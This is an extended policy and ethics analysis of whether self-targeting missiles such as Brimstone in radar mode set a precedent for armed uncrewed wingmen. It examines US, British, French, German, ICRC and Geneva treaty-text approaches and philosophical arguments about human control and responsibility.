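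The possible damage from a software fault also depends on how quickly someone can intervene. Gizmodo's *Autonomous killing machines are more dangerous* describes a 2016 report in which Paul Scharre made this argument. A faulty wingman could attack several times before anyone noticed, and hundreds of aircraft might run the same software. But missiles can share a fault too. If a Tornado crew fired twelve early Brimstones and saw the first one hit a bus, they could not stop the other eleven. A pilot who saw a wingman make the same mistake could order it to stop, as long as the link worked.

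## How national rules and treaty drafts treat missiles already in service

Governments and diplomats who write rules on autonomous weapons rarely treat missiles like Brimstone as a precedent. American policy classifies most of them as semi-autonomous, which exempts them from a special approval procedure. British policy has no category for them. The text that a UN expert group adopted in Geneva in September 2026 covers a missile in radar mode in some attacks but not others. How a rule classifies missiles also affects how it would classify an armed wingman.

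### Senior review in the United States

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary in charge of research for the first and the under secretary in charge of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the procedure if the military need is urgent.

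A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from all this, though it still needs a legal review and realistic testing. Nobody at that level has to consider whether a machine should select the targets, because by definition an operator has selected them. The AIM-120, which both American wingmen have now fired, normally falls into this class even though it can search with its own radar near the end of its flight.

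Mounting such a missile on an uncrewed jet does not change the missile's class. If a pilot picks out an enemy bomber and tells the wingman to attack it, a person has selected the target, and the Air Force could field the jet and missile together without senior review. The Air Force would need that review if the wingman's software picked the bomber, even with the same missile.

One provision applies only to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications fail, the system must not select and engage anything that an authorised operator has not already selected. A wingman whose communications were jammed could therefore finish attacking the column its pilot had selected, but could not search for another. The exemption also covers only weapons with no mode designed to work autonomously. A wingman built with a mode for choosing its own targets would apparently need the review even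 if the Air Force never planned to use that mode.

The directive is less strict about defence. It exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. A wingman could therefore be allowed to shoot down an incoming missile long before anyone had approved it to seek out and attack tanks.

This arrangement gives a programme office a reason to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous, which it can do most easily by interpreting "specific target group" broadly. If that description is accepted, the officials best placed to object never review the weapon. The update the president ordered in June 2026 could tighten or loosen any of these provisions.

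### British policy since 2011

In 2011 the Ministry of Defence did not intend to develop systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. Brimstone was consistent with that policy because a crew launches it. An uncrewed wingman on patrol might also have been consistent with it if the order to begin the patrol counted as human intervention, but the ministry did not have to decide whether it did.

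The ministry's June 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. The second option is a fair description of radar mode, and would also fit a wingman whose pilot set a patrol area, a period and a type of target. Of all the British statements, this one comes closest to treating the missile and the wingman alike, although a minister could still decide that a six-hour patrol required real-time supervision.

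In 2023, a House of Lords committee report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, because without one Britain would find it hard to make policy or take a full part in international talks. The government replied in February 2024 that it did not intend to adopt an official definition.

That refusal means the ministry never has to say whether radar mode meets a definition. British policy has left room for Brimstone for 15 years without discussing it. Ministers have named the missile in Parliament several times, but Wallace was talking about supplies for Ukraine and Pollard about clearance dates, and neither said how radar mode fits the policy. Carns came closer in the May 2026 remark about self-targeting missiles, but didn't name any.

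### France and Germany

France and Germany reject weapons that operate entirely outside human control, a description that would fit neither Brimstone nor a plausible wingman. Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. In 2021 the French ministry's ethics committee thought France should renounce fully autonomous weapons, but found partially autonomous ones acceptable if commanders set the framework in which the weapons operate and kept control of it. Germany's 2021 coalition government rejected lethal weapons completely outside human control.

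France and Germany have promoted a two-tier approach in Geneva, which would outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. A remote carrier that attacked air defences in an area chosen by a fighter crew would fall into the regulated tier, as would a radar-mode missile. Their position therefore does not stop either country from arming remote carriers. States have not agreed on the second-tier regulations, which would determine how far such a carrier could select its own targets.

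At the expert group's last session, Germany's delegate also preferred a description of autonomous weapons that was "broader rather than too narrow", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate was responding to other countries' fear that excluding "systems like fire-and-forget" would leave too much out.

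### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states in 2021 to adopt new binding rules. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would permit others, subject to four kinds of limit:

- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
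- the duration, area and scale of use
- the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time

Brimstone in radar mode looks for vehicles rather than people, although people are usually inside them, so it would avoid both bans if the crew understood its software well enough. A tank is military by nature, and the search is short and confined to a set area. The Sebha attack probably satisfied most of the limits, provided that no civilians were nearby. But the original missile would have had trouble meeting the requirement for supervision, since the crew could apparently do nothing after release. A wingman with a working data link would be easier to supervise, but it would search for much longer and over a much larger area. Either machine would also have trouble meeting the limits when used against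 small boats, because most are not military by nature.

The ICRC is still seeking a treaty. It published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026) three days before the expert group's final session.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the operator to verify the target in full before launch. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, thinks this is impossible when a weapon is looking for members of a category, because the duty is to verify the actual object under attack and there is no particular object to verify until the weapon has found one.

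If Sari is right, a crew firing Brimstone into an area where they merely expect to find tanks cannot finish the legal check before launch. The software completes it in flight by comparing a radar echo with a stored target profile. The crew can make that step almost trivial by establishing beforehand that everything in the area is a legitimate target, since their knowledge will not change much over a few seconds. An uncrewed wingman that finds its target five hours into a patrol would leave far more of the check to its software, unless a person was consulted.

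### The Geneva text

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, and the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* stresses that they include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack. In practice the parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements of a possible agreement.

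The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), clearly covered a missile in radar mode. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a weapon still counted if a person had set "the parameters of the target(s)", so loading a target profile and a search box would not have excluded Brimstone. Only one clause left room for an exemption, by mentioning "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later on.

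The same draft listed ways to control the effects of such weapons. States should limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters by itself, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can destroy itself. An early Brimstone, with its single attack, fixed search box and self-destruct setting, already meets nearly all of these conditions. A wingman with fuel and missiles left can keep searching and attacking, so engineers would have to build equivalent limits into it.

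By the group's last week, the description had a second sentence, about target selection, and much of the argument was over that sentence. Under the first sentence, a weapon could still fall within the description even if people had chosen "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excluded a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the specific target, or the specific group of targets, that it would engage.

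Delegates debated at length where to put the word "specific". The chair wanted "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each member of the group. Mexico wanted to remove the reference to a group. The vehicles that NATO had located at Sebha were a specific group, so the attack there falls outside the description under the chair's wording, but "group of specific targets" would bring it inside unless the crews had picked out every vehicle that a missile might hit.

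The chair kept the original order and put an explanation on record before the group adopted the paragraph. In the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair's example of a target that excludes a system is "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A system is still covered if it is given a class of targets and determines which objects within that class to attack. No delegation disputed this at that sitting. The example is nearly the same as the one in the American directive and has the same result for Brimstone, which is excluded when a crew fires it at a known column and covered when they fire it at whatever tanks may be in a district.

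The Geneva group departed from the American approach on a different point. India had proposed describing weapons "designed to" select targets rather than those that can. The group did not accept this, and the chair recorded that the description depends on a system's capability, not its purpose. A maker therefore could not exclude a missile by declaring that it was meant only for known targets, because the crew would have to use it only against such targets.

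Ireland called the second sentence a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target goes out of date while the weapon travels. This is a small problem for a missile that arrives within a minute but a large one for an aircraft on patrol, and the sentence applies equally to both. A wingman sent after a particular convoy would fall outside the description even if it searched all afternoon and came across several other convoys first.

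Brazil proposed to deal with this by referring to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The chair offered a shorter version, which would have required the personnel to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. A Brimstone crew could plausibly meet that condition, since the missile hits soon after they fire it, but a wingman that timed its own shots could not. The wording would have distinguished the missile from the wingman by who decides when to fire, but it is not clear that it was still in the text at the end of the week.

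### What the adopted text covers

The group formally adopted its report on 4 September. The final description, in paragraph 25, covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Sari on EJIL: Talk!, points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The looser wording could cover a whole network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires.

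This matters for an aircraft that carries self-targeting missiles. If a Gambit 6 chooses a valley and its SPEAR chooses a vehicle there, the two are operating together, and a government could not easily assess each one separately and find that neither did all of the target selection. A crewed fighter that passed on sensor data might also count as part of the system.

Britain joined the consensus and told a preparatory meeting the following week that it "warmly welcomes" the report, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On the chair's reading, crews must fire radar-mode Brimstones only at targets or formations that people have identified if Britain's support for the report is to be consistent with the ministry's assurance that it does not operate lethal autonomous weapons. The RAF used the missiles this way at Sebha,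 but no British minister appears to have stated it as a rule.

Turkey, which has fired an air-to-air missile from its own uncrewed jet, accepted the report with reservations. Its delegate read a later paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and said that human control did not mean constant direct control. A government that read the whole text this way could approve a patrol area in the morning and let an uncrewed wingman attack targets there all day.

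The adopted report is also weaker than the drafts. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations. The limits in the December draft are therefore better evidence of what many states would accept than of what all states accepted.

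### The votes and the review conference

Large majorities of states want negotiations on autonomous weapons. In the General Assembly, 161 states supported a resolution on the subject in November 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots, and 156 supported another a year later. The second resolution asked the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By September 2026, more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year before, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

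These votes were about whether to negotiate, and did not settle what to do with missiles already in service. A state could vote for both resolutions while expecting its own missiles to fall outside the treaty. The votes also do not show that states have accepted such missiles, since a government that wanted to ban radar mode could have cast the same votes.

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. At about two o'clock on the Saturday morning, the draft text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".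 By half past three both phrases were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also report that the parties failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty.

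Paragraph 25 therefore remains a working characterisation, as the chair called it. It is not binding, and the next round of talks can change it. Any state that dislikes how the paragraph treats its missiles can try to have them excluded, and can withhold consent until they are.

### Three ways to handle weapons in service

Anyone who drafts binding rules will have to write a definition that excludes existing missiles, exempt them by name or date, or include them and regulate how people use them. The table shows the usual result of each approach.

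| Approach | Radar mode, known column | Radar mode, any tanks in an area | Wingman choosing its own search boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define out by what the crew know | Outside the rules | Inside | Inside, unless people sent it after a known group |
| Exempt by name or date | Exempt | Exempt | Inside, as a new weapon |
| Include and regulate | Inside, and probably allowed | Inside, allowed if the area and time are small enough | Inside, under the same limits |

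Definitions that exclude missiles already in service have advantages beyond convenience. A crew that has found a column of tanks and checked its surroundings has done most of what the law asks of people who plan an attack, and it makes little legal difference which tank the missile then hits. A treaty that covered every such shot would weaken its authority by regulating attacks that few people object to, and would lose the support of governments that, as Marsh warned, will not give up weapons they own.

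The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, to which Britain, France and Germany belong, is a precedent for judging weapons by their features rather than by what the crew know. It does not cover a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Some sensor-fuzed weapons therefore remain legal. The negotiators counted the ability to find a target in the weapon's favour because they were worried about bomblets that scatter over an area and lie unexploded for years. States accepted munitions of this kind in a treaty, though they were not deciding whether machines may select targets in general.

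Whether the rules cover a wingman would depend heavily on the test chosen. If the test is whether people identified the target group, a wingman sent after a known convoy would be exempt, as the missile is. If drafters copied the cluster munitions treaty's approach and exempted weapons with listed features, such as a short search, a single attack and self-destruction, the rules would exempt Brimstone but cover every reusable aircraft.

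Exempting a missile by name or date is more candid. A government could admit that the missile's radar mode selects targets and keep it anyway because it has already paid for it and has used it carefully. Those reasons do not apply to a new aircraft. An exemption also implies that the general rule is against such weapons, so it would do more than the other approaches to stop anyone from citing the missile as a precedent. States could make the list of exempt weapons hard to extend by requiring unanimous agreement to each new entry, perhaps with conditions on use. Czechia has already asked for care with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

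Countries without such missiles would have reason to resent a cut-off date that let Britain keep Brimstone but stopped them from building their own. The United States stayed out of the 1997 landmine treaty after other negotiators refused its request for an exception for Korea. A cut-off date is also hard to apply to weapons that, like Brimstone, change through new versions and software. If the date were today, SPEAR would not be exempt, because it is not yet in service. If a new wingman launched an exempt Brimstone, the exemption would need to cover the missile's seeker but not the aircraft's choice of where to fire it.

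Including the missiles avoids these boundary disputes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes that common definitions already cover the missile-interception guns that most navies have had for decades. Once a definition covers a weapon, the useful questions are what it may attack, for how long and over how large an area. Article 36 proposed something similar in 2019, and Sari's argument supports this approach because it focuses on how people and machines divide the work rather than on the label. Brimstone could stay in service with few changes to the way Britain is known to have used it. It would then be an example of the limits that make machine selection tolerable, and a wingman would have to be shown to be capable of staying within them.

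This would hurt governments politically, since Britain could no longer say that it has no lethal autonomous weapons. The limits on duration and area would also need numbers, or at least a rule for working them out, and the December 2025 draft gave neither. Under that draft, one state could have taken "limited" to mean half an hour over one valley, and another a day over a whole province.

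## Whether accepting the missile concedes the principle

The last step of the precedent argument is that states that accept the missile have already conceded the principle. "Conceded" could mean that they can no longer object to the wingman without contradicting themselves. It could also mean that their practice shows that international law permits the wingman, or only that accepting the missile made the wingman easier to approve. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

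### Consistency, law and politics

The charge of inconsistency applies only to a person who accepts radar mode but objects to the wingman for reasons that also apply to radar mode. In *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) make a similar charge against the philosopher Robert Sparrow, calling his distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory". But someone who opposes wingmen because they would make wars too easy to start has conceded very little by accepting Brimstone. The charge also doesn't show that the wingman is acceptable, because a critic can become consistent by rejecting the missile as well.

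The legal claim requires more, because customary international law forms when states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law permits or requires it. For radar mode to have established a permission that covers wingmen, many states would need to have used or approved machine selection in circumstances like a long patrol, and to have understood it as machine selection. The public record contains one British salvo at vehicles that NATO had already located, probable use in Ukraine, and ministers' assurances that people control all British weapons. Those assurances make it hard to argue that Britain has established a right to let machines select targets, since they amount to a denial that it does so.

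Defenders of the wingman may not need the missile as a precedent, though. States are generally free to use a weapon that no rule forbids, as long as each attack complies with the law of war, and no treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as such. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* describes a view that would give military practice even less weight. It holds that basic legal principles derive from moral ones and that states may not reinterpret them to stay ahead in an arms race.

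The political claim is true if Brimstone has made ministers, officers or voters more willing to accept self-targeting wingmen. There are some signs that it has. Carns cited missiles when defending armed autonomy. In about 2011 the RAF officer Clive Blount, in *War at a Distance?*, described the automatic guns that shot down rockets in Afghanistan and observed that the role of the human in the loop was "being eroded". He then immediately asked about an armed autonomous aircraft with a human target. Noel Sharkey, in *Robots at war*, predicted that autonomous weapons would arrive "piecemeal" and with little warning. *Crimes of dispassion* offers a possible mechanism, in which official authorisation and routine wear down the moral restraint of the people who use such weapons.

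Brimstone's history is partial evidence against the view that accepting the missile concedes the principle. The RAF began with a missile that selected its own targets and within four years had added laser guidance so that a person could select them. Twenty-one years after Brimstone entered service, no RAF aircraft is known to select its own targets.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gives reasons to expect pressure for autonomy. Air combat keeps getting faster, and enemies can jam or destroy the radio links between people and uncrewed aircraft. Both are reasons to let the aircraft fire without human approval, and once one country does so, its rivals have a strong incentive to follow. This pressure would exist even if nobody had built Brimstone, so it is weak evidence that the missile made the wingman easier to accept.

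### If a machine must never settle who dies

The objection that counts most directly against radar mode is that a machine should not decide who dies, however accurate it is. The philosopher Peter Asaro defended a ban on this basis in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). Kahn (2022) quotes Asaro's refusal to allow "an automated system making the decision to take a human life", a position that Kahn calls Prohibitionism. Human Rights Watch adds that such machines cannot understand the value of a life and reduce people to data points. Brimstone's software cannot understand the value of a life either, and it has no data on the three people inside a T-72 because the radar registers only the vehicle. If six tanks are in the box and the crew fire three missiles, software determines which tank crews die, so the attack is wrong according to this objection.

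Some versions of the objection are narrower. Asaro's abstract describes a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority or capability "to initiate the use of lethal force". The crew of a Tornado initiate force when they release the missile, so using Brimstone seems to be compatible with this duty, while using a wingman that times its own shots is not. Heyns (2017) is concerned about computers that determine both whom to attack and when to release force. In radar mode, the crew hand over much of the first decision but still decide when to launch. Someone who objects only to a machine starting an attack can therefore accept the missile. This position is consistent, but it loses much of the original objection's appeal, because a soldier in one of the six tanks has little reason to feel more respected if a person chose when to launch but software chose which tank to hit.

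The objection could also be limited to weapons that look for people. Heyns's strongest phrase, "affront to human dignity", was about law enforcement, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), and police usually use force against people rather than armoured vehicles. This limit would exempt Brimstone, but also a wingman that looked only for tanks.

A strict prohibitionist can instead accept the result and condemn radar mode. Britain would lose less than it may seem to, because the RAF would keep the missile and its laser and give up a mode it is publicly known to have used on one morning. But the prohibition would also cover sensor-fuzed submunitions and the American BAT, which Sparrow describes as homing in on the sound of tanks. It might even cover homing torpedoes when more than one ship is in range. In the subtitle of *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and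 Sauer urge campaigners to "put human dignity first". Campaigners who follow this advice need an answer about missiles already in service, whereas those who emphasise the danger to civilians can leave many of these weapons out of a ban.

### Saying that the crew decided

The main alternative is to say that the person who chose the box and the target type, not the machine, decided who would die. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) notes that sensor processing determines the specific object, time and place of an attack, and infers that no person takes part in the decision to use force. The description fits radar mode fairly well, but the inference fails because a crew has decided to use force against whatever matching vehicles are in the box.

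The philosopher Michael Robillard defends a more general version of this reply. As Skerker, Purves and Jenkins report in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Robillard thinks that such weapons make no genuine decisions and only carry out conditional orders that people programmed into them. Brimstone's order might be to hit the first thing in the box that matches a tank. Skerker and colleagues object that this makes the weapon's designers responsible for the deaths. Soldiers accept that enemy soldiers may attack them, because the enemy runs the same risk, but they have no such relationship with engineers. If they did, an elderly engineer could be a lawful target 30 years after helping to design a bomber. This is a good objection to leaving the decision to programmers, but it does not apply to the Tornado crew, who are combatants and chose the box.

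Skerker and colleagues object to autonomous weapons on the grounds that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to enemies who can bear moral duties in return, and that those enemies may not pass the resulting permission to a machine. Similarly, they argue, a client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm. But they grant that a weapon too simple to be an agent is only the means by which a person kills. Brimstone is clearly that simple, so their objection doesn't apply to it, though it would still rule out a future machine that might follow the laws of war better than people do.

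That result is odd but not contradictory, because their complaint was never about accuracy. It does limit how far the objection applies to wingmen. Software that compares radar echoes with a stored profile does not become a moral agent when engineers move it from a missile to an aircraft. The wingman in the opening example, which searches a valley for tanks for half an hour, would probably count as a mere means too.

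If choosing the box and target type makes an attack the crew's decision, choosing a patrol area and target type might make it the pilot's decision too, but this argument becomes less convincing as the order gets broader. Suppose a general sends out a thousand aircraft to destroy all the armour in a country. The general has made a decision that covers every tank. In an ordinary army, junior officers and pilots then make narrower decisions about each attack, and some hold fire because of something the general could not have known. If the aircraft choose their own targets, nobody makes those later decisions. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support*, people maintain respect for those they attack to the extent that they still make the decision to kill. A person can plausibly claim to have made that decision only for circumstances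 they had some chance to consider.

### Who is responsible afterwards

Sparrow objects that nobody could justly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did. In his example, an aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the aircraft's choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

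Sparrow says that fire-and-forget weapons with limited autonomy raise no ethical questions beyond those that other long-range weapons raise. If a weapon is unpredictable only in that it sometimes hits the wrong thing, using it is like firing artillery, and the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk. This description fits Brimstone well, so a person can consistently hold Sparrow's view and accept the missile.

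The same view less clearly rules out the wingman. Sparrow compares the weapons that worry him to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to take the blame. A wingman that matches echoes to a profile has no reasons of its own and is not much like a child soldier. By Sparrow's standard, it may be closer to very long-range artillery.

A weaker version of the objection does apply to the wingman. An officer who approves a six-hour patrol at dawn cannot know that refugees will take the same road at noon. We could still blame the officer for approving a patrol whose effects nobody could foresee well enough, and often we should. The officer would then still be responsible, but for failing to take precautions.

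In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever such machines do. This would ensure that there was somebody to blame, but Sparrow thinks a dead soldier's family is also owed the reasons for the attack. A minister who had accepted responsibility for a whole fleet might know nothing about the vehicle that one of its machines hit. By contrast, NATO could have explained that it attacked the vehicles at Sebha because troops were reportedly shelling civilians there.

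### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

If the objection is that people cannot predict what the weapon will do or take proper precautions, one can consistently judge the missile and the wingman differently. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a single standard of control for all weapons. They want people to be able to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, to remain accountable, and to make the moral decisions that affect life and property. They use five levels of control, adapted from Noel Sharkey's. The Brimstone and wingman examples in the table are this report's additions.

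| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Brimstone in laser mode |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | A wingman that offers its pilot five vehicles |
| 3 | Software selects and a person must approve | A wingman that asks to attack one vehicle |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | The Phalanx ship-defence gun |
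| 5 | Software selects and attacks from goals that people set earlier | A wingman on patrol without supervision |

By default, they would require level 1 or 2, and they consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control. States could agree internationally on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules that depend on what the weapon is for, where it is used and how it works. For example, level 4 may be enough for a gun that only defends an occupied site against incoming rockets. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making all count in favour of more human control.

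Conditions of this kind can make even a crude sensor fairly safe. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots as “Evil Means”?*, notes that an army can lay anti-personnel mines around a fixed installation, mark the area and fence it off from civilians. Civilians are then much less likely to step on the mines, even though the mines detect weight no better than they would on a footpath.

Radar mode is hard to place on the scale. It looks like level 5, because the missile attacks using settings loaded before launch and nobody could approve or stop an early Brimstone's choice in flight. But in later work, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a crew firing a salvo at a specific line of tanks has defined the mission so precisely that the crew is choosing the targets, which makes it level 1. They treat Brimstone's search of a kill box as a borderline case in which the weapon appears to make the targeting decisions,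 and they would not exempt it from their default rule. They therefore divide Brimstone's uses in roughly the same place as the American directive, but their rule would forbid the kill-box search, while the directive would send it for senior review.

Under a scheme like this, a state that accepts radar mode against a known column has accepted only that use. It could approve a wingman that requests approval before each attack and refuse one that patrols without supervision. The main drawback is that governments would have to negotiate the exceptions, and each one could become another precedent that somebody tries to extend.

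### Differences of degree

A defender of the precedent argument could reply that most of these distinctions are matters of degree. The wingman searches for longer and over more ground than the missile, and its commander knows less about what it will find. If each small step in this direction is acceptable, there seems to be no point at which a critic can object.

This is a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about heaps. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then someone who removes the grains one by one would have to call the last grain a heap. Similarly, suppose it is acceptable for a missile to search for 20 seconds without a new human decision, and that one extra second never makes a difference. Adding 71,980 seconds, one at a time, would then make a 20-hour search acceptable too.

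Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some think there is an exact boundary that nobody can know. Others think that in the borderline region, the claim that one more grain makes no difference is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Very few conclude that a single grain is a heap. The reasoning also works backwards. If a 20-hour search needs a new human decision, and one second less never makes a difference, then a 20-second search needs one too. The same argument can be used to approve the wingman or condemn the missile, depending on where it starts, so it gives no reason to do either.

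Steps too small to matter individually can also add up. In the earlier invented example, a wingman on a six-hour patrol made 9.6 false matches, or about one every 37 minutes. Adding one second to the patrol hardly changes the risk, but adding six hours greatly increases it.

A boundary can be vague and still leave clear cases on either side. Nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, but noon is clearly day. Where people need a precise rule, they choose one, such as a fixed time after sunset when drivers must use headlights, and the rule is useful even though the exact time is somewhat arbitrary. Sparrow says the machines that worry him occupy a region that is "fuzzy at both the upper and lower ends". LOCAAS, which he says was designed to search 33 square miles (85 square kilometres), may well belong near the lower edge. Uncertainty about LOCAAS does not make it harder to classify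 a missile that searches for seconds or an aircraft that searches all day.

Whether a person or a machine makes the final decision to launch is not a matter of degree. A defender could point to intermediate cases, such as a wingman that asks for approval but fires if the pilot does not answer within ten seconds. Such cases make the boundary harder to draw, but they do not show that asking the pilot makes no difference.

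A military can cross a vague boundary in small steps without anyone deciding to cross it. An official approving a 25-minute search will probably compare it with the 20-minute search that a predecessor approved, and the predecessor may have compared that search with a 15-minute one. Each approval looks reasonable next to the last. Software updates make this easier, because an air force can extend a search without buying a new weapon. The best protection is to compare each proposal with the original case and to set a numerical limit before the increases begin. The limit may be wrong, but officials would have to argue openly for changing it.

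### Making the flight longer

A hypothetical Brimstone-like missile can stay in the air for as long as we like. It has one warhead and no data link, and its software and small search area stay the same however long it flies. Before launch, the crew check that the area contains tanks and no civilians.

If the missile flies for 20 seconds, a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover about 280 metres before it strikes. The crew can therefore rule out a bus being in the box at impact by checking the box and a narrow strip around it before launch. The information behind their launch decision is still good when the missile strikes, so they don't have to make another decision unless the box is somewhere that can change faster than that. In a crowded street, a child can run in front of a tank in two seconds, so a person may need to watch until impact, as the rules in Afghanistan required.

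If the missile circles for 20 minutes, the same bus can travel almost 17 kilometres, so the crew would need to know about traffic across hundreds of square kilometres. In most inhabited places they could not, and someone would have to make a new decision before the missile attacked. The missile is the same, but the crew's information is out of date. If the box were in a desert with no roads, or if troops had closed every road into it, the original check might still be good enough.

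After 20 hours, a new decision on whether to attack is needed, even in a desert so isolated that no civilian could have come near the tanks. The commander who launched the missile is probably asleep, and the reasons for attacking may have disappeared. The enemy might have surrendered or abandoned the tanks, or the two governments might have agreed a ceasefire.

Then suppose that the missile lands without finding a target, refuels and takes off again. Refuelling does not by itself require a new decision about targets, but landing makes it so easy for a person to check the box again that there would be little excuse for skipping the check. A missile that landed every 20 minutes to allow this would be under better control than one that circled all day. If the missile took off again by itself, it would also be making something like a release decision.

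Rearming matters more, because the first attack may have changed what is in the box before the machine attacks again. Survivors may be trying to surrender, and medics or local people may have arrived to help them. Somebody should therefore decide again after each attack, even if only a minute has passed since the last decision. The original missile never raised this problem, because it destroyed itself.

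A person must therefore decide again whenever the facts or reasons behind the last decision may have changed in a way that could make the attack wrong. Better sensors could extend the time between decisions, because the crew's original check would stay valid for longer if the missile could reliably detect that nothing had entered the box. But somebody would still need a way to signal a ceasefire to the missile, and software that detected new people would still have to determine whether their presence ruled out an attack.

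Not everyone would accept this answer. A strict prohibitionist would say that even with the 20-second missile, a human should have decided to attack the particular tank. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal might allow an official to accept responsibility for all 20 hours in advance. But the answer does not require an exact second at which a missile becomes a wingman, and it explains why the same flight time can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another.

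### The reverse argument

The comparison can also start from the wingman. If it would be wrong to let an aircraft select which people to kill, and the missile does the same thing, then perhaps it was always wrong to let the missile do it. There is no logical reason to start from the missile just because states already own it. Most people had never considered whether Brimstone selected its own targets, so their failure to object is weak evidence that their unease about wingmen is mistaken.

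At the least, this is a good reason to ask questions that governments have not answered publicly. Britain could publish the seeker's false-match rate, or disclose it privately to a parliamentary committee if it is too sensitive to publish. Ministers could also say whether the legal reviews limit radar mode to formations that somebody has already located, and whether a crew can now call off a missile after launch. Britain could do all of this without withdrawing Brimstone.

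The best reply is that much of the unease about wingmen concerns things Brimstone does not do, such as patrolling for hours, choosing when to launch or attacking again after its first strike. Someone who objects to wingmen for those reasons can consistently accept a missile fired at a column that the crew have just checked. Removing radar mode might also force crews facing a large armoured force to go back to cluster bombs like the one Brimstone replaced, which could endanger civilians more than a seeker that can reject a bus. Jenkins and Purves argue more generally that using an autonomous weapon can be consistent with respect if commanders expect it to kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

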